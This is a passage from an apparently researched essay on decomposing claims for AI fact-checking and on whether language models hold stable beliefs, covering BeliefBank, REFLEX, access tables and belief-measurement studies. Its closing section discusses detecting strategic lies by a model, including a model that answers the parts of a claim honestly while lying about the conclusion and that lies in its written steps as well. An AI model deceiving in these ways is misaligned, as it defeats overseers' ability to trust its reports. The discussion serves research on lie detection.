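| Parts with all the evidence repeated and no verdicts | 0.581 |
| Parts with all the evidence repeated and Qwen's verdicts | 0.434 |

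The clear gain requires people to have already judged every part. Repeating all the evidence for each part needs no human marking, but adding Qwen's own verdicts to that setup lowered the score from 0.581 to 0.434. On a larger set of claims from many fields, splitting the claims and repeating the evidence, without adding verdicts, lowered F1 from 0.755 to 0.688.

The researchers also conclude that a cautious checker, which often answers "unverified", passes on fewer harmful errors than a bolder one, but their figures give this little support. With matched evidence, the cautious checker's verdicts led to a score of 0.584, which varied widely between runs, while Qwen's led to 0.596.

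### Changing the answers that clash

Decomposition normally relies on the answers about the parts and discards the direct verdict. Another approach collects answers to many related claims and changes those that fit worst with the rest. *BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) describes an early system of this kind, built around the question-answering model Macaw. The system stores each answer with the model's confidence in it. People supply weighted rules, such as "if X is a bird, X has wings" and "if X is a bird, X is not a fish". A program called a constraint solver then looks for the true and false labels with the lowest total penalty, counting one penalty for overruling a confident answer and another for breaking a rule.

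Macaw, for example, answered that a pine is both a plant and a vertebrate. Rejecting "plant" would have conflicted with other answers, such as that a pine is a tree, so the solver rejected "vertebrate". The system can also include the model's earlier answers with a new question. When given the statement that a swallow is not a fish, Macaw stopped answering that swallows have gills.

Two years later, *Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) removed the need for people to write the rules. Its system, REFLEX, starts from the possible answers to a multiple-choice question and prompts the model for reasons why each might be true, then for reasons behind those reasons. It also adds the negation of each statement. It prompts the model to judge whether each statement is true and whether the reasons imply the conclusion. The resulting graphs average more than 350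 statements per question, and a solver again finds the set of changes with the lowest total penalty.

One of its questions clearly shows a model getting the parts right and the whole wrong. The model answered that heating ice melts it, that melting ice results in a puddle, and that these imply that heating ice will leave a puddle. But when asked directly whether heating ice will leave a puddle, it answered no, and the solver reversed that answer.

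In the table, consistency is the share of rules whose conclusion the system accepts, counting only rules whose conditions it accepts. Accuracy is F1 for BeliefBank and the multiple-choice score for REFLEX.

| System and test | Consistency, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| BeliefBank, animals and plants | 72.5% → 97.0% | 69.3% → 86.6% |
| REFLEX, EntailmentBank | 87.0% → 96.1% | 79.4% → 79.9% |
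| REFLEX, OBQA | 88.2% → 95.9% | 74.0% → 75.0% |
| REFLEX, QuaRTz | 85.7% → 96.6% | 80.2% → 80.0% |

Both systems made the answers far more consistent, but only BeliefBank made them much more accurate, and its test favoured it in two ways. First, the researchers labelled some facts by hand and derived the other labels from the same rules BeliefBank used, so an answer that obeyed the rules was likely to match the label. Second, Macaw was strongly biased towards answering yes. It accepted about 98% of the true statements, but only about 54% of the statements it accepted were true. Rules that forbid two statements from both being true are well suited to correcting this bias.

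REFLEX had only the model's own rules and beliefs to use. In about 30% of 50 questions it got wrong, it lacked a rule that the answer depended on. For example, it concluded that a person cannot survive the loss of a lung because its graph had no rule that one lung is enough. About 30% of the 50 involved false beliefs that the solver failed to correct. Enforcing consistency can also spread an error, as when BeliefBank's solver rejected the correct answer "a rat is not a cat" because rats, like cats, have tails and catch mice.

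More recent work uses solvers differently. Cheng and colleagues describe CLOVER, a 2025 system by Ryu and colleagues for logic problems stated in words. Earlier systems lost some of a sentence's logical structure in translation. To address this, CLOVER has the model first work out how the clauses of a sentence depend on each other, then translate them into formal logic one after another. A solver does the final inference from the premises of the problem and does not overrule the model's beliefs about the world.

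Translation can also lose facts that seem too obvious to state. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a rule that a person who reads a book gains knowledge, along with the fact that Harry read *Walden*. A solver cannot conclude that Harry gained knowledge without the further facts that Harry is a person and *Walden* is a book. A language model asked directly would probably reach that conclusion without them.

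### A date lost in the split

The opposite mistake, a verdict that follows too easily, is harder to notice. Take the claim "Winston Churchill was British prime minister when twelve countries founded NATO in 1949." A careless split gives two parts:

- Winston Churchill was British prime minister.
- Twelve countries founded NATO in 1949.

Both parts are true, and a model with accurate historical information will label them true. The rule for "and" then gives a verdict of "true" for the whole claim. But Clement Attlee was prime minister in 1949, and Churchill did not return to office until 1951. The split lost the link between the two dates. If the first part had been "Churchill was British prime minister in 1949", the model could have rejected it, and the verdict would have been right.

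The same thing happens when the parts of a claim no longer refer to the same person. "The prime minister who won the 1953 Nobel Prize in Literature was in office in 1949" is false, because the winner, Churchill, was out of office that year. But a prime minister did win the prize, and a prime minister was in office in 1949. The second question has to name Churchill to avoid the mistake.

A better model can solve this problem only if it also splits the claim or checks the split. In the Churchill example every answer is correct, so more reliable recall would not help, and a consistency check on the two parts would find no conflict. If a stronger model also judges whole claims more accurately, a splitting method that improved a weak model's verdicts overall, despite its errors, may make the stronger model's verdicts worse.

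Asking about the whole claim keeps the date, but the checker may overlook a part that lacks evidence. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that when its system left a claim with several parts undivided, it often accepted the claim on evidence for only some of them. A checker that found one document on Churchill's time in office and another on the founding of NATO could wrongly accept the undivided claim, just as it could after a careless split.

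Whether splitting a claim helps depends on how accurate the model's direct verdicts are. As a rough calculation, suppose a model is right about each of two parts 97% of the time, its errors are independent, and 4% of splits change the meaning enough to spoil the verdict, which is about the share of splits in *VetScore* that changed the meaning at all. The verdict derived from the parts is then right in at least 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.96 = 90% of cases. Splitting would help a model whose direct verdicts are right 70% of the time and hurt one whose direct verdicts are right 95% of the time. GPT-4o answered 7.6% of the SOCRATES questions correctly when it answered immediately and 92.8% when it wrote out steps, so it had much to gain from splitting when it could not write. A model that can reason in writing before it answers has much less to gain from someone else's split.

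Part of the risk can be avoided by prompting the model to judge whether the reasons imply the conclusion, as REFLEX does. The fact-checking procedure that Hu and colleagues tested lacks this step. Here the question would be whether Churchill's having been prime minister and NATO's founding in 1949 guarantee that he was in office at the time. They do not, and the question can be answered without the dates he served. Asking for the direct verdict as well takes one more question, and a disagreement between the two verdicts is a reason to recheck how the claim was split before trusting either.

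## Whether the model holds one belief that the parts reveal

A model's direct verdict on a claim can disagree with the verdict derived from its answers on the parts, even when the split is sound. Suppose a model affirms, in every wording, that Scarlett Johansson was born in 1984 (A) and that the United States hosted the 1984 Summer Olympics (B). Together, A and B imply that the United States hosted the Summer Olympics in the year she was born (C), but the model denies C when it must answer at once. What does the model believe about C?

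There are four main answers:

- Blocked access: the model believes C but can't use that belief when it has to answer immediately.
- Fragmented belief: it believes C for some questions or tasks and not for others.
- New inference: it believed only A and B, and decomposition produced a verdict on C that it did not have before.
- No stable belief: its answers depend so much on the prompt that none of them counts as a belief.

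### Closure and logical omniscience

The question would be easy if belief obeyed closure, the requirement that anyone who believes some claims also believes what follows from them. The model would believe C, and its denial of C would misstate that belief.

Some standard theories imply closure. One represents a person's beliefs by the possible worlds (complete ways things could be) that those beliefs leave open. Believing A rules out every world in which Johansson was born in another year, and believing B rules out every world in which another country hosted the 1984 Games. C is true in all the remaining worlds, so on this theory the person believes C even if they have never thought about it.

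The same theory implies logical omniscience, which means believing every truth of logic and mathematics, because those truths hold in all possible worlds. It also implies deductive omniscience, which means believing everything that follows from one's beliefs. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* notes that ordinary thinkers have neither. A model that affirms A and B but denies C lacks deductive omniscience.

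Some apparent failures only reflect ignorance of what words mean. In *Logical omniscience*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz imagines walking around in a T-shirt without knowing whether it is warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit. He knows it is warmer than 10 degrees Celsius, which is the same temperature, but he doesn't know the Fahrenheit scale.

In the hard cases, the person knows everything needed and still misses the conclusion. Schwarz explained to his daughter why a number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is. A number with the digits a and b equals 10a + b, or 9a + (a + b). Since 9a is always divisible by 3, only a + b matters. She already knew each of these facts but had not put them together. Schwarz considers such failures a problem of accessing knowledge rather than lacking it.

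People therefore fail closure all the time, and nobody concludes that they have no beliefs, so the gap alone can't prove that a model has none. The comparison with people is limited, because in Schwarz's typical example a person can combine two or three facts and fails with seven or eight, while GPT-4o failed on most SOCRATES questions, which require two. But people usually think silently before they speak, so it may be fairer to compare a model's immediate answer with the first thing that comes into a person's head.

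### Blocked access

In *Fragmentation and information access*, Elga and Rayo (2019) use a puzzle to argue that people can have information without being able to use it for a given purpose. The puzzle is to find an English word that ends in the letters "mt". Most people have to think, even though they know how to spell "dreamt". If someone had told you that "dreamt" ends in "mt", you might have thought you already knew that. On their view, solving the puzzle lets you use information you already had for a new purpose, but gives you no new information.

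Back-patching is the best evidence that something similar happens in language models. It corrected many failures without giving the network any new information, so in those cases the network already contained the information required to answer correctly.

The model may not have held the answer, though. Someone who knows how to spell "dreamt" has stored the fact that solves the puzzle. The model has stored A and B, and the second pass may do the missing lookup instead of uncovering a belief about C.

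The model could also have stored C itself, because some document stated it. In that case it does have a belief that it could be blocked from accessing, but the belief is a memorised link that doesn't depend on A and B. Decomposition would reach the same verdict separately, from A and B, so it would agree with the stored belief partly by luck.

### Fragmented belief

The idea that one mind can hold several separate bodies of belief goes back to David Lewis's 1982 article *Logic for Equivocators* and Robert Stalnaker's 1984 book *Inquiry*. In an example that Elga and Rayo adapt from Lewis, Andy treats Charing Cross Road as running east to west when he walks to Leicester Square, and as running north to south when he goes there by train. Closure can hold within each body of belief but fail across the two, because Andy never uses both at once.

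Elga and Rayo describe such minds with an access table, which lists the information a person can use immediately in each kind of situation. In their main example, Jack says at once that Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H when someone mentions her, but he can't think of her name when someone asks who lives in 23-H. If we say only that Jack believes Beatrice lives there, we wrongly predict that he can recall this in both situations, and if we say that he doesn't believe it, we wrongly predict that he can recall it in neither.

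An access table for the model in the opening example might look like this:

| Question | Information the model can use |
|---|---|
| When was Johansson born? | She was born in 1984 |
| Who hosted the 1984 Games? | The United States |
| Who hosted the Games in her birth year? (immediate answer) | Nothing relevant |
| Who hosted the Games in her birth year? (with written steps) | The United States |

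Calling the model confused would be less informative. Elga and Rayo imagine a witness who picks bearded men out of police line-ups but describes a beardless man to the sketch artist, and a second witness who does the reverse. Both could equally be called confused, so we can't use that label to predict what either will do.

If every pair of facts needed its own row, the table would only list what the model did in the tests. Elga and Rayo ask for situations narrow enough to capture most of the behaviour but broad enough to form a pattern. One row for chains that run through a country and another for chains that run through a year would meet that standard.

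Schwarz also objects that the fragmentation models he knows of don't explain why someone can combine three facts but not eight. The same objection applies to language models. In Subramani's informal tests, GPT-6 Astra could follow longer chains than GPT-5.6 Sol. A limit on the number of steps looks more like limited processing than separate bodies of belief.

Even with a complete table, we would have to decide whether the model believes C. Stalnaker counts a person as believing a claim if any of their belief states implies it, so the last row would be enough. Elga and Rayo reject that rule for their tables and would ascribe the belief only if the table predicts enough of the behaviour people expect from someone who has it. By that standard, a chatbot that nearly always writes out its reasoning could believe C, while the same network in a product that allows only immediate answers might not.

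### New inference

Someone who knows the multiplication tables can work out that 17 × 24 = 408, but it would be odd to say they believed it before doing the calculation. If knowing the premises were enough to believe a conclusion, anyone who understood the axioms of arithmetic would already believe every theorem. On this view, a model that infers C from A and B has formed a new belief rather than reported one it already held.

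The best evidence comes from Balesni and colleagues' study of invented couples. The models had learned both facts, but their outputs showed no sign of the combined fact until the models wrote the spouse's name.

Elga and Rayo criticise a similar view of Jack, on which he starts to believe that Beatrice lives in 23-H only when he hears her name. They ask what about Jack, before he hears it, explains why he answers so quickly. If nothing does, his memories are not part of his state of mind. If his memories do, a description of his mind must still specify which questions bring back which memories, which is the information in an access table.

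This objection is stronger for Jack than for the model. Jack must have stored the fact he recalls, but a model can reach C if it has stored A and B and can reason from them, so we need not assume it already believed C.

The two views also differ less than they seem to. If A and B belong to separate fragments, no fragment implies C until something brings A and B together. Rayo and Elga, in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, model a single mind as a family of credence functions (assignments of degrees of belief), one for each kind of choice. In their model, new obvious logical information becomes available as attention shifts during a train of thought. They hold that rationality requires people to engage often in trains of thought that make their minds more unified, but doesn't require logical omniscience. A defender of new inference could accept nearly all of this and disagree only about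 whether the person believed the conclusion from the start.

Whether a model believes C may depend more on how quickly it can use C than on whether it has stored C. Elga and Rayo borrow an analogy from Rohit Parikh about people who buy books online. Some buyers care only that a book ships quickly, not whether the seller had it in a warehouse or printed it on demand. If believing something requires only being able to use it promptly, then a model that reliably works out C inside the network believes C, even if it has never stored it. A model that must write a sentence first is a harder case, because it can't act on C until it has written the sentence, even if that takes less than a second.

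### No stable belief

Under a common test from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, a system has a belief if treating it as having that belief lets us predict what it does. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adopts this test and warns that it is often hard to apply to language models. A change of context easily changes what a model appears to believe, and a model may treat the description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. If a model answers "Canada" in one conversation and "the United States" in the next, neither answer helps us predict what it will answer in a third conversation.

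Early experiments give this view some support. In *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021) tested models with about 100 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The models gave consistent answers to paraphrases less than 70% of the time. The researchers also changed one belief at a time and recorded which other answers changed with it. Many of these links between beliefs made no sense. The researchers concluded that the models had belief-like qualities only to a limited extent.

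However, they warned against setting the standard for belief so high that it excludes many claims people sincerely make. Instability also can't explain every gap. A model that gives the same answers to A and B in every wording, and the same wrong answer to C, is stable but incoherent.

### Conditions for belief in a language model

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four conditions that an internal state must meet to count as belief-like. Each condition is a matter of degree.

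The first is accuracy on questions where the model should know the answer. Accuracy alone is weak evidence, because other properties can coincide with truth in a set of test statements. Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences to a set of common facts, and the accuracy of existing probes fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

Coherence requires the state to respect logic and probability, and to stay the same when someone rewords a sentence. It also requires a method that measures belief in "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author" to work on the two joined by "and", in either order. A gap on joined claims would directly violate this condition, provided the probe measures whether the whole sentence is true and not just how many of its parts are. Chained claims also test whether the model can find a fact that the sentence doesn't state.

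Uniformity means that the same method of reading beliefs works across subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein allow the method to include a rule for where to look for each kind of sentence, so uniformity could hold even if the truth of "A and B" appeared at a later layer than the truth of A. Finally, use requires the model to rely on the state when it produces its output. Researchers can test this by changing the state and checking whether the model's performance gets worse.

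All four conditions concern states inside the model, so a wrong answer about C does not show whether they hold. The model might represent C accurately but fail to use that representation because access to it is blocked. Or it might have no such representation, in which case decomposition has produced something new.

In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) ask whether models have any obligation to be coherent. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, but a toaster is arational, because norms of rationality don't apply to it. They argue that these norms don't apply to a model trained only to predict text either. Its internal states work well if they help it predict the text, and that text contains contradictions. Training that rewards truthful answers can give some of those states a new purpose, which is to be true. Those states can then be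 beliefs, and coherence norms apply to them.

An argument from accuracy explains why aiming at truth requires coherence. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.6 but "A and B" a probability of 0.8, which is incoherent. Giving both 0.7 would bring it closer to the truth whatever the facts are. The table shows the sum of the two squared errors, where lower is better.

| The facts | Error with 0.6 and 0.8 | Error with 0.7 and 0.7 |
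|---|---|---|
| A and B are both true | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| A is true, B is false | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| A is false | 1.00 | 0.98 |

Hofweber and colleagues also define a model's degree of belief in a claim. They ask "Is it the case that p?" and divide the probability of a "yes" answer by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". If the model gives "yes" 0.6, "no" 0.2 and everything else 0.2, its degree of belief is 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 0.75. (The full definition adds up all the ways of agreeing and disagreeing.)

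Under this definition, the model's degree of belief in C is whatever the direct question about C brings out, so a verdict derived from A and B is not its belief, however accurate. Ward and colleagues reach a similar position more simply, by treating consistent answers to direct questions as evidence of belief.

It is hard to judge how well a model meets its obligations. If a model tuned for truthfulness contradicts itself, it may have failed to be rational, or it may have faithfully learned from contradictory text. To separate these explanations, Hofweber and colleagues began related experiments with a model trained from scratch on text whose coherence they could control. The model's internal probabilities appeared to track how incoherent the text was.

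### A test of whether one belief guides many decisions

The most thorough behavioural test is Smolin and Wilder's *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (September 2026), which examined whether a single hidden number, interpreted as a degree of belief, can predict a model's responses to many different requests about the same case.

The study used 500 cases in each of three settings. In the first, the model received a patient's profile and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which some players secretly try to eliminate the others, and judged whether a given player was a werewolf. In the third, it predicted which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

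For every case, they put 16 separate requests to the model. Three asked how likely the event was: as a number, as a range, and on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 asked for a decision. One was a plain choice, such as whether to screen the patient. The remaining 12 presented the same four decisions in three ways:

| Probability at which to act | As a bet | As the cost of errors |
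|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | win 2 points or lose 1 | missing a case is 2 times as bad as a false alarm |
| 20% | win 4 or lose 1 | 4 times as bad |
| 10% | win 9 or lose 1 | 9 times as bad |
| 5% | win 19 or lose 1 | 19 times as bad |

The three versions in each row are equivalent for anyone who wants the best average result. A bet that wins r points or loses 1 is worth taking when the probability of winning is above 1/(r + 1).

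Smolin and Wilder then fitted a statistical model with one hidden number z, between 0 and 1, for each case. The reported probability varies around z. For a decision with two options, the chance of acting follows

logit P(act) = α + β × logit(z),

where logit(p) is the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), α and β are fitted for each request, and β must be positive. A stronger belief can therefore only make the model more likely to act. Without that restriction, z could encode almost any pattern of behaviour, and calling it a belief would mean little.

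They estimated z from the three likelihood reports and used it to predict the decisions, then estimated it from the decisions to predict the reports. For the most capable of the nine models, the predictions ranked 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, and accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation. Weaker models did much worse. Adding a second hidden number for each case did not improve the predictions. For the best models, a single reported probability achieved more than 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined.

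The wording of a decision often changed what the weaker models did. Many required a higher probability to act when the choice was a bet than when the prompt stated a cut-off. These framing effects largely disappeared in the strongest models, whose fitted cut-offs were also closest to those in their instructions.

The weaker models' decisions still tended to rise and fall with the same hidden number, as if each framing put one shared quantity on a different scale, so Smolin and Wilder don't conclude that these models have no beliefs. A model can therefore give an event a 60% chance and decline a bet that would be worth taking at that probability, even though both answers may depend on the same underlying state.

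This is good evidence against the view that no language model has stable beliefs. In an access table, nearly all the rows for a given case are the same in the strongest models. But the test has two limits that matter for C. The models were instructed to give their reasoning before they answered, so the results don't cover immediate answers. All 16 requests also concerned one claim, so the study did not test whether a model's belief about one claim fits its beliefs about others.

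A formula that turned a patient's data into a single risk score, and used that score in every decision, would also do well on this test. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that models have beliefs. They claim that treating models as if they have beliefs leads to good predictions.

They also tested how beliefs change as a model reasons. For 30 cases in each setting, they had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate pieces of reasoning about each case, then asked for a probability five times after each piece. Differences between the pieces of reasoning explained about half of the variation among answers to the same case. Because this is a share of the variation, it doesn't show how far the beliefs moved.

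In a related test, Smolin and Wilder used a model's answers after one piece of reasoning to predict its answers after another. The predictions were still better than guessing, but they were generally more accurate when both sets of answers followed the same reasoning. The researchers conclude that it can be useful to attribute a belief to a particular run of a model (its parameters together with the text so far) as well as to the model in general.

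For the question about C, this means that a model's beliefs may change when it writes "Johansson was born in 1984". Its verdict after the sentence is good evidence of what it believes then, but weaker evidence of what it believed before.

### How the answers fare against the evidence

On SOCRATES, models from 2024 did far better when the bridge entity was a country than when it was a year. Random instability would not produce such a regular difference, and an access table can record it without explaining it. The pattern makes most sense if models had learned to make some silent inferences and not others. A model could then have a usable belief about one combined claim and none about another, so whether it holds a single belief may depend on the claim.

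The contrast between invented and natural facts supports the same conclusion. Llama 3 8B could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one immediately, but not two invented facts that it had learned separately. If the model had always believed the combined claim but lacked access to it, we would expect at least a faint preference for the right city when both facts were invented. Balesni and colleagues found almost none. The belief could still exist in a form that doesn't affect the output, but then it would fail Herrmann and Levinstein's use condition.

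Edits that don't spread to related answers count against a single belief shared by the separate and the combined questions. Suppose an editor changes the model's answer about Stevie Wonder's mother, but its answer about the mother of the singer of "Superstition" stays the same. Fragmented belief predicts this, and so does the idea that the model stored the combined fact separately. But this evidence is weak because many editing methods may change only how a model answers certain phrasings. Hase and colleagues made this possibility testable by checking paraphrases and implications separately. After an edit to "a viper is a vertebrate", they would check the paraphrase "vipers are vertebrates" and the implication "a viper has a brain". If an edit fails on the paraphrase, it never changed the belief, so its failure on the implication isn't evidence against a single belief.

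A model's success with a chain of thought, such as GPT-4o's on SOCRATES, could mean that writing unblocked a belief, that it brought two fragments together, or that the inference created the belief. All three explanations predict the same improvement, so the result can't distinguish between them. It counts only against the view that the model's answers are too unstable to be beliefs, because a model could not combine facts so reliably if its answers about them changed with every prompt.

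Together, these findings favour new inference as the explanation for fully invented chains and for most of the 2024 models' failures with years. Given the back-patching results, blocked access could still explain some failures on natural facts. Fragmented belief is a useful description but a poor hypothesis, because it is compatible with nearly any result.

### An experiment that would separate the answers

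Smolin and Wilder's method could be adapted to A, B and C. Researchers would ask about all three in many ways, including open questions, true/false questions, bets and practical choices, and would allow no reasoning before the answer. They would use cases without shortcuts, such as an invented first fact and a real second one, and repeat each question in several wordings to measure noise. Provided that the model always gets A and B right, its immediate answers about C would distinguish the possibilities:

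| Immediate answers about C | Best explanation |
|---|---|
| Right in nearly every task, but wrong in one kind of question | blocked access |
| Right in some tasks and wrong in others, with the same division each time | fragmented belief |
| At chance in every task until the model writes or reads the bridge entity | new inference |
| As different between wordings as between tasks | no stable belief |
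| The same wrong answer in every task | a false belief about C that conflicts with A and B |

The first two rows differ only in degree, and Jack's trouble with his neighbour's name would fit either. In the last row, a model that consistently answers "Canada", and bets accordingly, has a belief about C that its answers on the parts don't reveal.

Looking for C inside the model would help only if the method were too simple to work out the answer by itself. Patchscopes doesn't meet that requirement because it lets the model keep processing the copied state. Researchers would also have to remove the state they found and show that answers in other tasks got worse.

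### Consequences for truth detection

A derived verdict shows what follows from the claims a model accepts. Anyone who only wants to know whether C is true can use it without settling what the model believes. It is only as reliable as the model's answers about the parts and the way the claim was split.

The verdict derived from the parts is a poorer guide to what the model will do. If the model has to act at once on whether the United States hosted the Games in Johansson's birth year, it may act on its direct answer, "Canada". Someone who wants to predict that action should ask the direct question under the same conditions, including the same opportunity to reason. If the model will reason in writing before it acts, the derived verdict is likely to be the better predictor.

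The difference matters most for detecting lies. To deceive someone strategically, a model must say something it believes to be false, so showing that it deceived someone requires showing what it believed. A detector that treated the derived verdict as the model's belief would count every failure to combine facts as a lie.

Most of the detector's alarms could then be false. Suppose a model makes 1,000 combined claims and lies in 10 of them, and the detector catches all 10. If the model also fails to combine the facts in 20% of the other 990, the detector raises 198 false alarms, and only about 5% of the mismatches it finds are lies.

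A mismatch may still be worth investigating, since a model might answer harmless questions about the parts honestly and lie about the conclusion. One check is to compare its error rate on the suspicious claims with its error rate on claims of the same form and difficulty where it has nothing to gain from lying. If it gets 42% of the suspicious claims wrong and 40% of the others, the ordinary failure to combine facts explains nearly all the errors. If it gets 90% of the suspicious claims wrong, and the errors are always in its favor, that failure is not a good explanation.

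Asking the model to write out its steps is a weaker check, because a model that lies about the conclusion can also lie about the steps. The definition of belief from Hofweber and colleagues doesn't help here either, because it takes the model's answers as evidence of what the model believes. They say the definition doesn't work for a model that has learned to lie.
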